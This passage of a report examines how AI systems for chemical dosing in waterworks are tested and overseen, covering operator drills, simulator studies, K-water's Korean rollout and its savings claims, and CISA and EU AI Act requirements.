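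Amazu and colleagues use a simpler measure, reaction time, which runs from the start of the fault until the operator switches to manual control. Here it would be 16 minutes. Software can calculate reaction time from the log, but the result doesn't show whether the operator failed to see the problem or saw it and hesitated. An operator who missed the problem may need a better screen, while one who hesitated may need more training or clearer authority to overrule the AI.

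An operator can click "acknowledge" without noticing the fault. Amazu and colleagues treat many acknowledgements as a possible sign that the operator has overlooked the critical alarm. It is more reliable to have operators say aloud what they think is wrong while an observer notes the time.

Some drills should contain no fault, and the AI should choose a dose that looks odd but is right, perhaps because the water is unusually cold. Otherwise an operator who takes over in every storm would get a perfect score. Even if operators catch the fault in ten out of ten independent drills, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

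### Experiments in a simulated control room

Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87 of them. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. One group had a basic alarm system. A second had prioritised alarms, which filtered out the less important ones. A third also had on-screen procedures instead of paper ones. A fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected faults early and recommended what to do.

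Each person faced three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed and a backup started slowly. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. The operator couldn't repair this fault from the control room, and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague on site could repair it.

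The table shows the main statistically significant changes as the researchers added each aid.

| Aid added | Pressure fault | Nitrogen fault | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures; longer control of the reactor; less accurate adjustments |
| On-screen procedures | Faster final adjustment | More consistent performance | Fewer acknowledgements |
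| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery; fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery; more accurate adjustments; safer outcomes | More acknowledgements |

The AI helped people deal with the two simpler faults faster, but it made little measurable difference in the alarm flood, when they most needed help. It also didn't significantly change the share of people who failed in any of the three scenarios. With only 21 people in each of the two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

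The group with prioritised alarms had fewer failures in the flood than the group without them. If prioritising had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance. The result is only a hint that a utility might gain more from prioritising its alarms than from adding an AI.

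*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people on the same simulator, with and without AI advice. The two studies probably share participants, so they aren't independent evidence. People with the AI again worked faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload, but the plant ended up in much the same state in both groups. In the detailed results, the AI group had lower situational awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the plant), although the abstract reports an increase.

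Abbas and colleagues also describe a nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. None of these experiments involved a waterworks. The formaldehyde sessions lasted 15 to 18 minutes, too short to show how people watch an AI at the end of a night shift or after it has been right for a year.

### Too many alarms

ISA-18.2, a widely used standard for industrial alarm systems, treats about six alarms an hour as an acceptable average for one operator and about twelve as the most a person can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, which leaves the operator less than a minute for each.

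A storm can easily trigger many alarms at once. If a plant has eight filters, and each has one alarm for turbidity and another for clogging, a single bad dose can set off 16 alarms. The AI's own warnings add to the total. The hypothetical fault detector that raised 14 false alarms a day on ordinary data would account for about a tenth of the acceptable daily number of alarms.

Software can group the 16 filter alarms into one message, but it should keep the alarm for a frozen meter separate. In the drill, the storm explains almost everything on the screen, so an operator could easily assume it explains the odd dose too.

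### Over-reliance and lost practice

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as correct and scored any departure from them as human error. This is reasonable for measuring whether people can follow good advice, but it can't show whether they would reject bad advice. Eye tracking showed that people using the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures. Those who trusted it more also reacted faster. A utility should worry about quick acceptance when a stuck meter is giving the AI false readings.

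A test in a waterworks should therefore include wrong recommendations, some of them plausible, and count how many the operators accept. The formaldehyde system showed an exact value only when it fell within a range calculated by a second model, and otherwise showed only the range. This is worth copying on a dosing screen, provided that the second model doesn't depend on the same faulty reading as the first.

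Over a longer period, operators may forget how to choose a dose themselves. Kim Byung-gi, who runs the waterworks in Busan, South Korea, said in 신's *정수장에 축적된 AI 데이터 기술 활용… 상수도 행정 공진화 실증* (2026) that AI would let anyone make the same decisions without skilled workers. Busan has reason to want this because its experienced staff are retiring and it lacks replacements, according to 서울신문's *스스로 판단하고 운영까지… 부산 상수도 ‘AI 스마트 혁신’* (2026).

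But a city that relies on AI because it has too few skilled operators can't also count on them to take over when the AI fails. Kim warns that inaccurate data produces nonsense results, and somebody would need to take over when that happens, but neither article explains who. Busan's platform has one AI that detects faults and another that proposes a response, but the second isn't an independent check if it depends on the first one's output.

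Staff may also do fewer of the routine inspections that help them stay familiar with the equipment. Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진* reports that K-water plans to introduce robots at 44 plants by 2030 and expects them to take over 61% of condition checks, such as looking for visible faults. Utilities can measure any loss of skill by running the same manual-dosing drill before they introduce the AI and every six months afterwards. If they also run it at a similar plant without AI, they can separate the AI's effect from that of staff turnover.

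### K-water's plan to explain the AI's decisions

K-water's AI helps run treatment at 44 plants, but operators have struggled to see why it makes its decisions, according to 이 (2026), in *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다*. In June 2026 the Korean company MakinaRocks announced that it had won a contract for a pilot system to explain the AI's decisions.

In the system MakinaRocks (2026) describes, operators will be able to read a plain-language explanation of a decision, generated by a language model, and consult manuals and diagnostic reports on the same screen. A chart will show how much each measurement contributed to the AI's prediction. The system will run on servers in K-water's regional offices, without an internet connection.

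Explanations of this kind could help an operator spot a strange decision, such as a large increase in coagulant that depends entirely on one pH reading. They would help less in the storm drill. The chart would correctly show that the dose was based on a turbidity reading of 25 NTU, but the operator would still need another meter to discover that the river was at 45. If a model doesn't use algae counts, its explanation can't show that an algal bloom has made the dose wrong.

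The written reasons could also be wrong. *AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* (Mounce, Mounce and Boxall, 2025) notes that language models sometimes invent details, and recommends having them retrieve relevant documents before they answer. This should make a summary of a manual more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons given for a dose match the dosing model's calculation. Testers could check this by comparing a few hundred explanations with the contribution charts.

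Neither MakinaRocks nor 이 reports any measured effect on operators, and K-water's description of its AI plants doesn't mention explanations. MakinaRocks describes the problem as limited trust and adoption, so it may be tempted to judge the project by how often operators accept the AI's advice. By that standard, an explanation that persuaded operators to accept wrong doses would count as a success. A better trial would give the storm drill to two groups of operators, one with explanations and one without, and compare how many wrong doses each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected.

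### Does a human in the loop make the system safe?

People often argue that an AI is safe if a human can overrule it. This can only be true if

time to notice + time to act < time until harm becomes unavoidable

In the drill, the operator took 16 minutes to switch to manual, and the first badly filtered water reached the outlet 45 minutes after the fault. The operator had enough time to act, and the plant had somewhere else to send the water. Many treatment processes and most changes in tank level are slow enough for an operator to take over in time.

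Pressure surges happen much too fast for an operator to stop. A main can break before the next SCADA reading reaches the operator's screen, so the protection for valve movements has to be a limit on closing speed in the local controller.

Even when a process is slow, an operator with no independent reading can take over too late. Suppose the plant in the drill had only one turbidity meter. The conventional dose would have been wrong too, so no gap would have appeared on the screen. The first sign of trouble would have been the filtered water exceeding 0.3 NTU at minute 65. Reacting as before, the operator would have taken over at minute 71, after 46 minutes of seriously inadequate dosing instead of 11. Some of the inadequately dosed water would already have left the filters. The operator would also have had no reliable reading for choosing a new dose, and a jar test takes half an hour or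 more.

A second meter is therefore probably the most useful improvement, especially if it works on a different principle or sits at a different point, so that dirt or a power fault is less likely to disable both. Where a second meter would cost too much, operators can take regular samples by hand instead, though this is slower.

Operators also need to practise without the AI. Newton argues in *Building The Augmented Operator* that managers should train certified staff to supervise automation and question a model's outputs. Operators will find it hard to question a dose if they have not recently chosen one themselves, so a utility could schedule regular shifts of manual dosing, first in calm weather and later in simulated storms. Practising on the real plant carries some risk, but without it staff would get their first practice during an emergency.

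An automatic fallback can act before anyone notices the problem. If the plant in the drill had switched to conventional dosing based on the second meter as soon as the gap reached 10 milligrams per litre, the filtered water would have exceeded 0.3 NTU for 5 minutes instead of 11. A threshold of 5 milligrams per litre would have prevented the breach, but it would switch the AI off more often when the AI was right. Shadow mode can show how often that would happen.

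Abbas and colleagues propose a fallback in the opposite direction, in which software predicts that the operator is about to fail and offers to automate the recovery. Such predictions are still uncertain. Amazu and colleagues cite an earlier control-room study where software classified an operator's workload correctly about 72% of the time, and a crew's only 61%. Handing control to the AI would also be a mistake if the AI had caused the problem. When the AI fails, the fallback should be conventional automation where the plant has it, because an overloaded operator may not be ready to run everything by hand. Staff should still rehearse a failure of both turbidity meters, since conventional dosing would then be wrong as well.

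## Trials and rollout in working waterworks

Staff can practise handling a bad chemical dose on a simulator, but engineers can only learn how often the AI proposes one by running it at a working plant. They usually give it more control in steps, starting with a trial in which it has none. The largest published rollout is K-water's in South Korea, at more than 40 plants.

### Recording decisions without using them

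In shadow mode, the log stores each dose the AI calculates beside the one the operator gave. Engineers should freeze the software first, because results from a program that keeps changing don't describe any single version. They should also save each decision as the AI makes it. If they calculate the decisions later from the plant's archive, they may use readings that arrived late or that a technician has since corrected, which the AI would not have had at the time.

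The log records how often the data connection fails, how often the AI recommends a dose outside the hard limits, and how far its doses differ from the operators'. When they differ, either dose could be the better one. Staff can sample the river water at that moment and run a jar test with both doses. This gives some evidence of what the AI's dose would have done, although a jar test does not reproduce the plant's filtration.

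The plant responds only to the operator's doses, and the AI uses that response to make its next recommendation. Suppose the water needs 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre, the AI recommends 24, and the operator gives 30. The water comes out clear, and nothing in the low turbidity reading shows that 24 was too little, so the AI may recommend 23 next. After a month, the log would pair the AI's low recommendations with clear water that the operator's higher doses produced.

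Shadow mode can also miss a fault caused by delays. Suppose an AI raises the dose by 2 milligrams per litre every five minutes until turbidity falls, but a change in dose takes 40 minutes to show. Under closed-loop control, it would raise the dose by 16 milligrams per litre before the first increase had any visible effect, and it might then cut the dose just as far. In shadow mode, the operator's dose brings the turbidity down, so the plant never goes through these swings. A simulator with the right delay would reveal them.

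### Letting operators choose

In advisory mode, the AI affects the water only through the recommendations that operators accept, so the results reflect the AI and the operators together. An AI that recommends a dose every hour for 12 weeks makes 2,016 recommendations. If operators reject 1% of them, or about 20, the water may stay clear throughout, but under closed-loop control the pump would have delivered those 20 doses. Before giving the AI more authority, engineers should examine each rejected dose, using jar tests or a simulator to estimate the harm it would have caused.

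Comparing the hours when operators followed the AI's advice with the hours when they didn't would make the AI look better than it is, because operators are more likely to reject advice during a storm, when the water would have been worse whatever they did. In a fairer trial, engineers would randomly choose the days on which operators see the recommendations, then compare all the days in each group, including those on which operators saw the advice and rejected it. They should leave out the first few hours after the recommendations are turned on or off, since the tanks still hold water from before the change.

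### Handing over one part of the plant

In a cautious closed-loop trial, the AI controls the dose of one chemical on one treatment line, within narrow limits and while experienced staff are on duty. For example, the local controller might accept only doses within 10% of the conventional dose. If the conventional dose is 40 milligrams per litre, the AI can set any dose from 36 to 44.

Narrow limits reduce the possible harm, but also how much can be learned from the trial. Nobody would find out what happens when the AI chooses a dose of 30. If a storm requires 50 while the conventional formula still gives 40, the limit holds the AI to 44 even if it correctly chose 50. The log should therefore record both the dose the AI chose and the dose applied.

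Plants with two parallel lines can compare AI with conventional control by using each to dose one line, so both treat the same river water in the same weather. Swapping the control methods between lines every few weeks cancels out differences between the tanks. If the lines share filters, engineers have to compare the water before it mixes, so they can measure the AI's effect on settling but not on filtration.

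Companies don't always explain how they decided to hand over control to an AI. In 2024, SK ecoplant announced that its AI, which had only advised operators, would choose and carry out actions without them, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. The company had first run its own experiments at a wastewater plant. A utility buying such a system should ask for records of when operators overrode the AI's advice, and for test results from someone other than the seller.

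### The KICT trial

The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) has tested a system that checks each coagulant dose in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the plant. According to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, seven AI models predict the best dose every hour. The digital twin then tests the prediction, and the system uses the result in controlling the real plant. In a 12-week trial for an official performance certificate, the system used an average of 6.88% less coagulant than "previous methods", and turbidity stayed at or below 1 NTU.

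Whether 1 NTU is a good result depends on where KICT measured it, which Asia Business Daily doesn't report. In water leaving the filters, 1 NTU is the highest reading the World Health Organization's target allows. In settled water that hasn't yet been filtered, it would be unremarkable. Korean dosing studies often use 1 NTU as the limit for settled water, so KICT probably measured it there. If so, the trial result doesn't show how well the filters performed.

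The article also omits the plant's name, the season and whether any storm or equipment fault occurred during the trial. The trial lasted twelve weeks, about one season. If the river was clear throughout, the task was easy, as it was for the Drayton Valley agent that cut its winter dose to zero. "Previous methods" could mean the operators' doses in the weeks before, their doses a year earlier, or a fixed formula. The saving was only 6.88%, so a slightly cleaner river than in the comparison period could account for all of it.

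Setting the dose once an hour would be too slow for some storms. In the storm drill, the right dose rose from 20 to 50 milligrams per litre in about half an hour, and a system that had set the dose just before the storm would have kept it at 20 throughout that rise. An hourly system would need a rule that triggers a new calculation whenever turbidity jumps, or a faster conventional control loop beneath it.

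KICT could make the trial much more informative by publishing how many predictions the virtual plant rejected. If it rejected many, the models often propose bad doses. If it rejected none, the check had no effect on the result, and a later test would have to show that the virtual plant can stop a bad dose.

KICT researchers 오, 안 and colleagues give more detail about a similar system on a small test plant in *기계학습 기반 응집제 주입농도 예측모델의 파일럿 규모 혼화⋅응집⋅침전 공정 적용성 평가*. This system also used seven models, from simple regression to neural networks. The models received the temperature, turbidity, pH, conductivity, alkalinity and flow of the incoming water, along with the coagulant dose from 24 hours earlier. At each step the system used the model with the lowest error.

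The average dose in the test plant was 7.03 milligrams per litre, 34.1% less than the 10.67 at the full-size plant. The turbidity of settled water averaged 0.33 NTU in the test plant, 27% higher than the full-size plant's 0.26, though 오 and colleagues call these levels similar. The test plant covered only mixing, clumping and settling, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra particles would have passed through a filter or clogged it sooner.

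The size of the cut is also puzzling. The best model had a typical error of 0.866. If that figure is in milligrams per litre and the models learned from the full-size plant's past doses, their recommendations should have been close to its operators' doses, not 3.64 milligrams per litre lower. Differences in the water, the equipment or the training data may explain part of the saving. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* (2025) reports a similar cut of 33.7% in on-site evaluations. This evidence doesn't justify budgeting for savings of a third, because KICT's certified trial and K-water's rollout both produced much smaller savings.

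### What K-water automated

K-water's system covers the whole treatment process. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes models that learn from one to three years of a plant's data and make new predictions every one to five minutes.

| Process | What the AI predicts | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Level of the treated-water tank | Inlet valve opening |
| Coagulation | Type of incoming water and the dose it needs | Coagulant dose |
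| Mixing | Stirring needed at the current temperature | Stirrer speed |
| Settling | Amount of sludge | When the sludge collectors run |
| Sand and carbon filters | Number of filters needed and the level in each | Which filters run, and when |
| Ozone | Ozone remaining in the water | Ozone dose |
| Disinfection | Time in the settling tank and chlorine lost to the air | Chlorine dose |

For coagulation, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as normal water, high turbidity, heavy rain or excessive algae, and then applies a model suited to that type. This suits a river whose water quality changes with the weather, but it gives testers two more things to check. When the water is near the boundary between two types, the software could switch back and forth between models that recommend different doses. The data also cover at most three years, so the heavy-rain model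 was trained on no more than three summers.

The filter schedule also merits a separate test because electricity prices are among its inputs. Running fewer filters when power is expensive would push more water through each one and could cause a turbidity spike. Testers could combine a price peak with a jump in turbidity to see which the software prioritizes.

Three other systems choose pump combinations, diagnose failing machinery, and monitor camera footage for fires, intruders and injured workers. At Hwaseong, the pilot plant south-west of Seoul, BizData led a group of 16 smaller firms that supplied the four systems, according to *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study by the Blue Dot Network, which certifies infrastructure projects. Two firms supplied the software that doses chemicals. If the other plants run the same program, a single fault in it could cause failures at several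 plants.

### Testing and expansion overlapped

K-water spent $2.73 million on the pilot and $31.9 million on the expansion, of which the government paid 30%. The expansion cost about $750,000 for each additional plant. The dates in the table come from Shin, except for the months of the pilot, which come from Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025), a report on a visit to Hwaseong by Asian water utilities.

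| Period | Work | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | First AI chemical dosing | Hwaseong |
| January 2021 – April 2022 | Pilot of the full AI system | Hwaseong |
| 2021–2024 | Digital-twin pilot, costing $2.16 million | Hwaseong |
| 2022–2024 | Expansion | 43 plants in total |
| 2024 | Performance verification | Not stated |
| September 2024 – May 2025 | Definition of AI levels and tools for evaluating them | For local waterworks |

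The pilot took 16 months, including construction, so it covered only one summer. K-water adopted its national strategy in August 2022, four months after the pilot ended, according to 신. The digital-twin pilot finished in the same year as the expansion, so K-water could not have waited for its final results before fitting the other plants. Shin describes the twin as a three-dimensional model linked to maintenance records and live data, and says a decision-support system is still planned. K-water seems to have treated the twin as a separate project rather than as a place to test the AI.

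Performance verification of five processes came in the last year of the expansion, when K-water also developed the evaluation method. The published accounts contain only one result that appears to predate the expansion, a 4% cut in chemical use from the dosing work of 2019 and 2020, and even that figure comes from slides dated October 2025. The company may well have done thorough checks earlier, but the accounts don't include turbidity records, stress scenarios or a period in shadow mode.

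Hwaseong was also a favourable place for a pilot. The plant, completed in 2018, has ozone treatment and carbon filters after its sand filters. These extra steps can make up for some dosing errors that would affect customers' water at a simpler plant.

### Why the savings figures differ

Accounts of K-water's savings give at least six different annual totals.

| Source | What the figure covers | Reported saving |
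|---|---|---|
| K-water | AI plants, none named | More than 4% of chemical costs and 5% of electricity costs |
| Blue Dot Network | Hwaseong | 14% of chemicals and 10% of power |
| Blue Dot Network | 43 plants, projected | 9.5 billion won a year |
| Shin | 43 plants | $6.65 million, $6.76 million or $6.79 million a year |
| 신 | 43 plants | 9.4 billion won in 2024 and 11 billion in 2025 |

Most of the totals are consistent. At the exchange rate Shin uses, the three dollar figures come to between 9.2 and 9.4 billion won. In April 2026, two newspapers covering the same export contract reported different savings. 신 gave 9.4 billion won a year, while The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam* gave about 11 billion. They were probably quoting figures for different years. The rise between 2024 and 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that the AI improved, since the same electricity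 saving is worth more when prices go up.

The percentages are harder to reconcile. The 14% cut in chemicals at Hwaseong is more than three times K-water's 4%, and neither source states the baseline or period. Blue Dot Network also credits Hwaseong with a 117% carbon reduction, which a 10% cut in power use couldn't produce. The plant has solar panels over its settling tanks, so some of the environmental figures may have little to do with AI.

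Shin attributes $3.15 million of the annual saving, or 46%, to lower inspection costs, $1.94 million to chemicals, $1.44 million to electricity and $0.25 million to prevented accidents. The largest benefit therefore comes from inspecting equipment less often, which has risks if staff become less familiar with the plant. Better dosing saves only about $45,000 per plant a year. One contamination incident could easily cost more, so even a small increase in the risk of one would outweigh the chemical savings.

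K-water has spent 48.1 billion won on the 43 plants, according to 신. At 11 billion won a year, the savings would cover that in a little over four years. The published totals don't show whether K-water has subtracted the cost of maintaining the software and retraining its models.

The effect on staffing is unclear. When the visiting utilities toured Hwaseong in October 2024, it had 25 employees, who worked two shifts in teams of four. Blue Dot Network reports a 78% gain in labour efficiency. If that means 78% more output per hour of work, the same output would take 44% fewer hours. Neither source gives the number of employees before the pilot, which is needed to check the gain against the size of the workforce.

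### How much the AI does by itself

Accounts of the same rollout describe the AI as anything from fully autonomous to advisory. Blue Dot Network writes that the Hwaseong system adjusts to sudden changes in water quality and "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". Tokyo Metropolitan Government reports that the visitors from other utilities noted minimal human involvement in the AI's chemical dosing.

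Accounts from 2026 are more modest. K-water divides autonomy into initial, advanced and full levels, and 신 reports that its plants are still at the initial level. Asia Today describes the AI as assisting people, with full autonomy as a goal for the next four years. K-water hired MakinaRocks to make the AI's decisions easier to understand, and the firm's *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026) says that operators' difficulty with the AI's recommendations has limited their use of it.

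These accounts could all be accurate if Hwaseong lets the AI set doses directly while operators elsewhere treat it as an adviser. K-water could settle the matter by publishing, for each plant and process, the share of hours in which the AI's decisions went to the equipment without approval. Without that figure, the rollout shows that a company can install AI at dozens of plants in about three years, but not that those plants can safely run under closed-loop control.

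The number of plants and the completion year are also slightly uncertain. 신 reported in February 2026 that K-water had finished all 43 plants in 2024, but in May 신 gave 2025 as the final year. MakinaRocks counts 44 plants, which matches the number of large regional plants in K-water's robot programme, so the difference in number may come from how people count plants rather than from a new installation.

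### Moving beyond the first plants

K-water is now taking the system to plants it doesn't run. Its first export contract, worth about 1.1 billion won, is for the Kenh Dong plant in Ho Chi Minh City, which can treat 200,000 cubic metres a day and supplies some 380,000 households. Six months later, K-water signed a second contract, for a Hanoi plant that can treat 300,000 cubic metres a day. That project will cost about 1.94 billion won over three phases, according to 주 (2026), in *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*. The second contract was signed before the first plant could have completed a full year with the AI. Korean operating records are also a weak guide to Vietnam's warmer, differently polluted water, so both plants will need their own data and tests.

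South Korea's government is considering AI for more than 400 local waterworks, according to 신. Busan plans to start building at its Myeongjang works in late 2026 and finish in 2029. Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) forecasts that the project will cut annual operating costs by about 5%. But the city will install the AI while it rebuilds the works, and new pumps and tanks could save 5% without AI. To separate the two effects, Busan would have to run the rebuilt works under conventional control for part of each season.

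Busan calls Myeongjang South Korea's first AI plant for local waterworks. Daejeon had already scheduled an AI coagulant system at its Wolpyeong works for full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. The two claims can both be true because Daejeon automated one process and Busan plans to automate many. An official count of "AI plants" would mean little unless it separated plants with one automated process from those with many.

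### How common operational AI is

The same problem affects surveys of utilities. In the US survey completed before ChatGPT appeared, 24% of the utilities that replied had used AI, but only 13% of those contacted replied. If none of the others used AI, the share among all those contacted was about 3%. None of the 49 that replied had a fully integrated application running continuously, so it is unlikely that more than about 6% of similar utilities had one.

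Later evidence also suggests that advice is more common than control. Most of the full-scale digital twins in the 2025 review of the water sector only advised operators. The summary of AI use by companies in England and Wales doesn't separate advice from control.

Project descriptions can also omit whether software or an operator controlled the equipment. Anglian Water's Safe Smart Systems, a £7.5 million project around Ely and Newmarket in eastern England, should count as evidence for closed-loop control only if its records show which set-points the software changed without an operator's approval. A survey could collect this information by asking, for each process, who or what sent the last command to the equipment.

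### Failures, overrides and control groups

The Korean accounts list savings and awards but no wrong doses, failed sensors or returns to manual control, though some of these must have happened over several years at more than 40 plants. The accounts also omit the number of operator overrides, which a plant's control system normally logs. Most of them come from K-water, its suppliers or newspapers covering its announcements, all of which have little reason to publicise faults.

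In a separate Korean programme, the government spent more than 60 billion won on a trial of smart wastewater plants at 17 sites, hoping to cut electricity and chemical costs. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써* reports that the programme had no performance criteria and that five of the sites used more electricity or chemicals during the project. The figures became public after a member of parliament obtained them from the ministry.

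Wastewater plants differ from waterworks, and some of the five may have treated more or dirtier sewage than before. But a national total would have hidden all five plants. K-water's saving of 9.4 billion won could likewise hide plants where costs rose, or where costs fell but turbidity got worse.

K-water also had a ready-made control group, because it converted its plants over about three years and for much of that time some had the AI while others were still waiting. Comparing the two groups month by month would have removed much of the effect of weather and electricity prices, especially if K-water had chosen the order of conversion at random. The plants' archives should still hold the chemical, turbidity and alarm records for those years, so K-water could make a rougher comparison now. The government could still choose the order at random for the 400 local waterworks.

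## What guidance and law require before deployment

Guidance or law can require a government to define what would count as failure before it pays for a rollout. South Korea did not do this for its smart wastewater plants. The main European rules and the joint advice from Western security agencies give utilities an order of testing and a long list of documents to produce, but no score that an AI has to reach before it sets a chemical dose.

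### Joint guidance for industrial plants

The most practical advice is the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and eight other agencies published on 3 December 2025. They advise operators to ask first whether established technology would do the job without AI. For coagulant dosing, that means comparing the AI with a well-tuned conventional formula.

If AI is the right choice, engineers can try many versions quickly in crude tests on dedicated equipment. Later tests, still outside the working plant, connect a real controller to a simulated plant, a method called "hardware in the loop". The AI sends commands to the controller, the controller drives simulated pumps, and the simulator sends readings back. Such a test would show whether the controller rejects a set-point of 11,000 and could expose a valve limit hidden in a supplier's code. But the chemistry is still simulated, so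 a dosing system also needs a test plant.

The AI should enter the working plant only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. The agencies leave each operator to decide how much is sufficient.

Under the guidance, operators should set fallback thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation, for example when the AI's performance drops too far, but they again choose the numbers themselves. Both thresholds compared in the storm drill would comply, although only the tighter one would have prevented the turbidity breach.

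CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where an AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in. The guidance discourages closed-loop control but does not forbid it.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. This clearly covers a language model that sets a chlorine dose. It may also cover one that only forecasts demand, as in WaterAdmin, because a bad forecast can still lower the pressure. Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but a utility would need test results from its own kind of plant before setting this advice aside.

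CISA also recommends contracts that require the supplier to tell customers if it learns that the AI can give improper advice, and that let the operator switch AI features off. These terms would be useful in a national rollout. If 40 plants run the same program and a fault appears at one, the notice could let the other 39 act before it affects them.

All of this is voluntary, and the guidance sets no pass mark. Safety requirements can easily end up without a number, as in the guidance's worked example of an AI that predicts failures in an industrial generator. The fictional company wants 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 30 days' warning of a failure, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". CISA adds that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial plants, so a utility might struggle to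 find a suitable outside certificate.

### When the EU treats water AI as high-risk

The European Union's binding AI Act allows high-risk AI but attaches duties to it. High-risk uses include safety components in the management and operation of the water supply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret that phrase narrowly. A system counts only if it performs a safety function, helps to run the water supply, and belongs to a utility that its government has identified as a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

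The table gives some of the examples in the draft and on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system | Yes | It is a safety component in drinking-water distribution |
| Prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component in drinking-water distribution |
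| Detection of odd data in a power grid | Yes, if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns | It monitors those functions |
| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems keep working independently |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warning of a coming power cut, sent to a control room | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |

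Neither water example involves treatment, so whether a dosing system qualifies depends on the definition. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote that definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

Under the draft guidelines, a supplier could argue that a closed-loop coagulant doser sold to save chemicals is not a safety component. The guidelines exclude systems that only improve cost or efficiency, and they describe a safety component as one that directly protects the infrastructure's "physical integrity". A wrong coagulant dose can make thousands of people ill without damaging any pipe or tank.

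The amended Act makes that argument hard to defend. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation, but any system whose failure would endanger health still counts as a safety component. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission applied similar reasoning to household gas appliances. Software that makes the burner more efficient is a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because a failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. By the same logic, the doser is very probably a safety component.

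The supplier could still cite the plant's other protections, because the Commission says the assessment should consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. This is reasonable if the backup is independent, which the alarm and shutdown at Oxford, Massachusetts, were not.

It is also unclear whether putting an operator in charge changes the answer. The Commission states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within a listed use. Yet its example of a power-cut warning system is exempt partly because a person in the control room decides how to respond. A supplier whose system only recommends doses could cite that example to argue for exemption, while a regulator could cite the general statement to argue against it.

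The Commission also excludes software used solely for cybersecurity. The Singapore testbeds show that faults and attacks can look identical in a plant's data, so the same detector could be exempt when sold to detect intruders but high-risk when sold to detect chemical leaks.

The rule applies only to critical entities. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same AI system is therefore outside the high-risk category if a utility without that status uses it. Governments will probably give the status to large utilities before small ones, although small plants may have less equipment and fewer staff to catch an error. A utility without the status can apply the high-risk requirements anyway by writing them into its purchase contract. The draft does not require a utility to tell the supplier whether it is a critical entity.

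These interpretations could change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, two months before the new definition became law. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of the final version by early December.

### What high-risk status requires

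Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the Act, attach the CE mark and register the system. The utility, as the deployer, must manage how staff use the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

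The main testing duty is in Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined in advance. This goes further than the joint guidance because it bars providers from choosing a threshold after running the tests. But providers still set the threshold themselves, so one supplier could accept a harmful dose in one storm out of 1,000 and another in one out of 50. Both would have defined a threshold, but the second would have to defend its choice as appropriate to a waterworks.

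The provider of an AI system for water supply also judges its own compliance. Of the uses the Act lists, only biometrics currently involves an outside assessment body, so a utility that wants independent tests has to ask for them.

A utility becomes the provider itself if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. An engineer who connects a commercial language model to the chlorine controls could therefore give the utility all the duties of a provider. The July amendment requires the original provider to help the utility by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Sellers of general-purpose models have an obvious reason to specify this.

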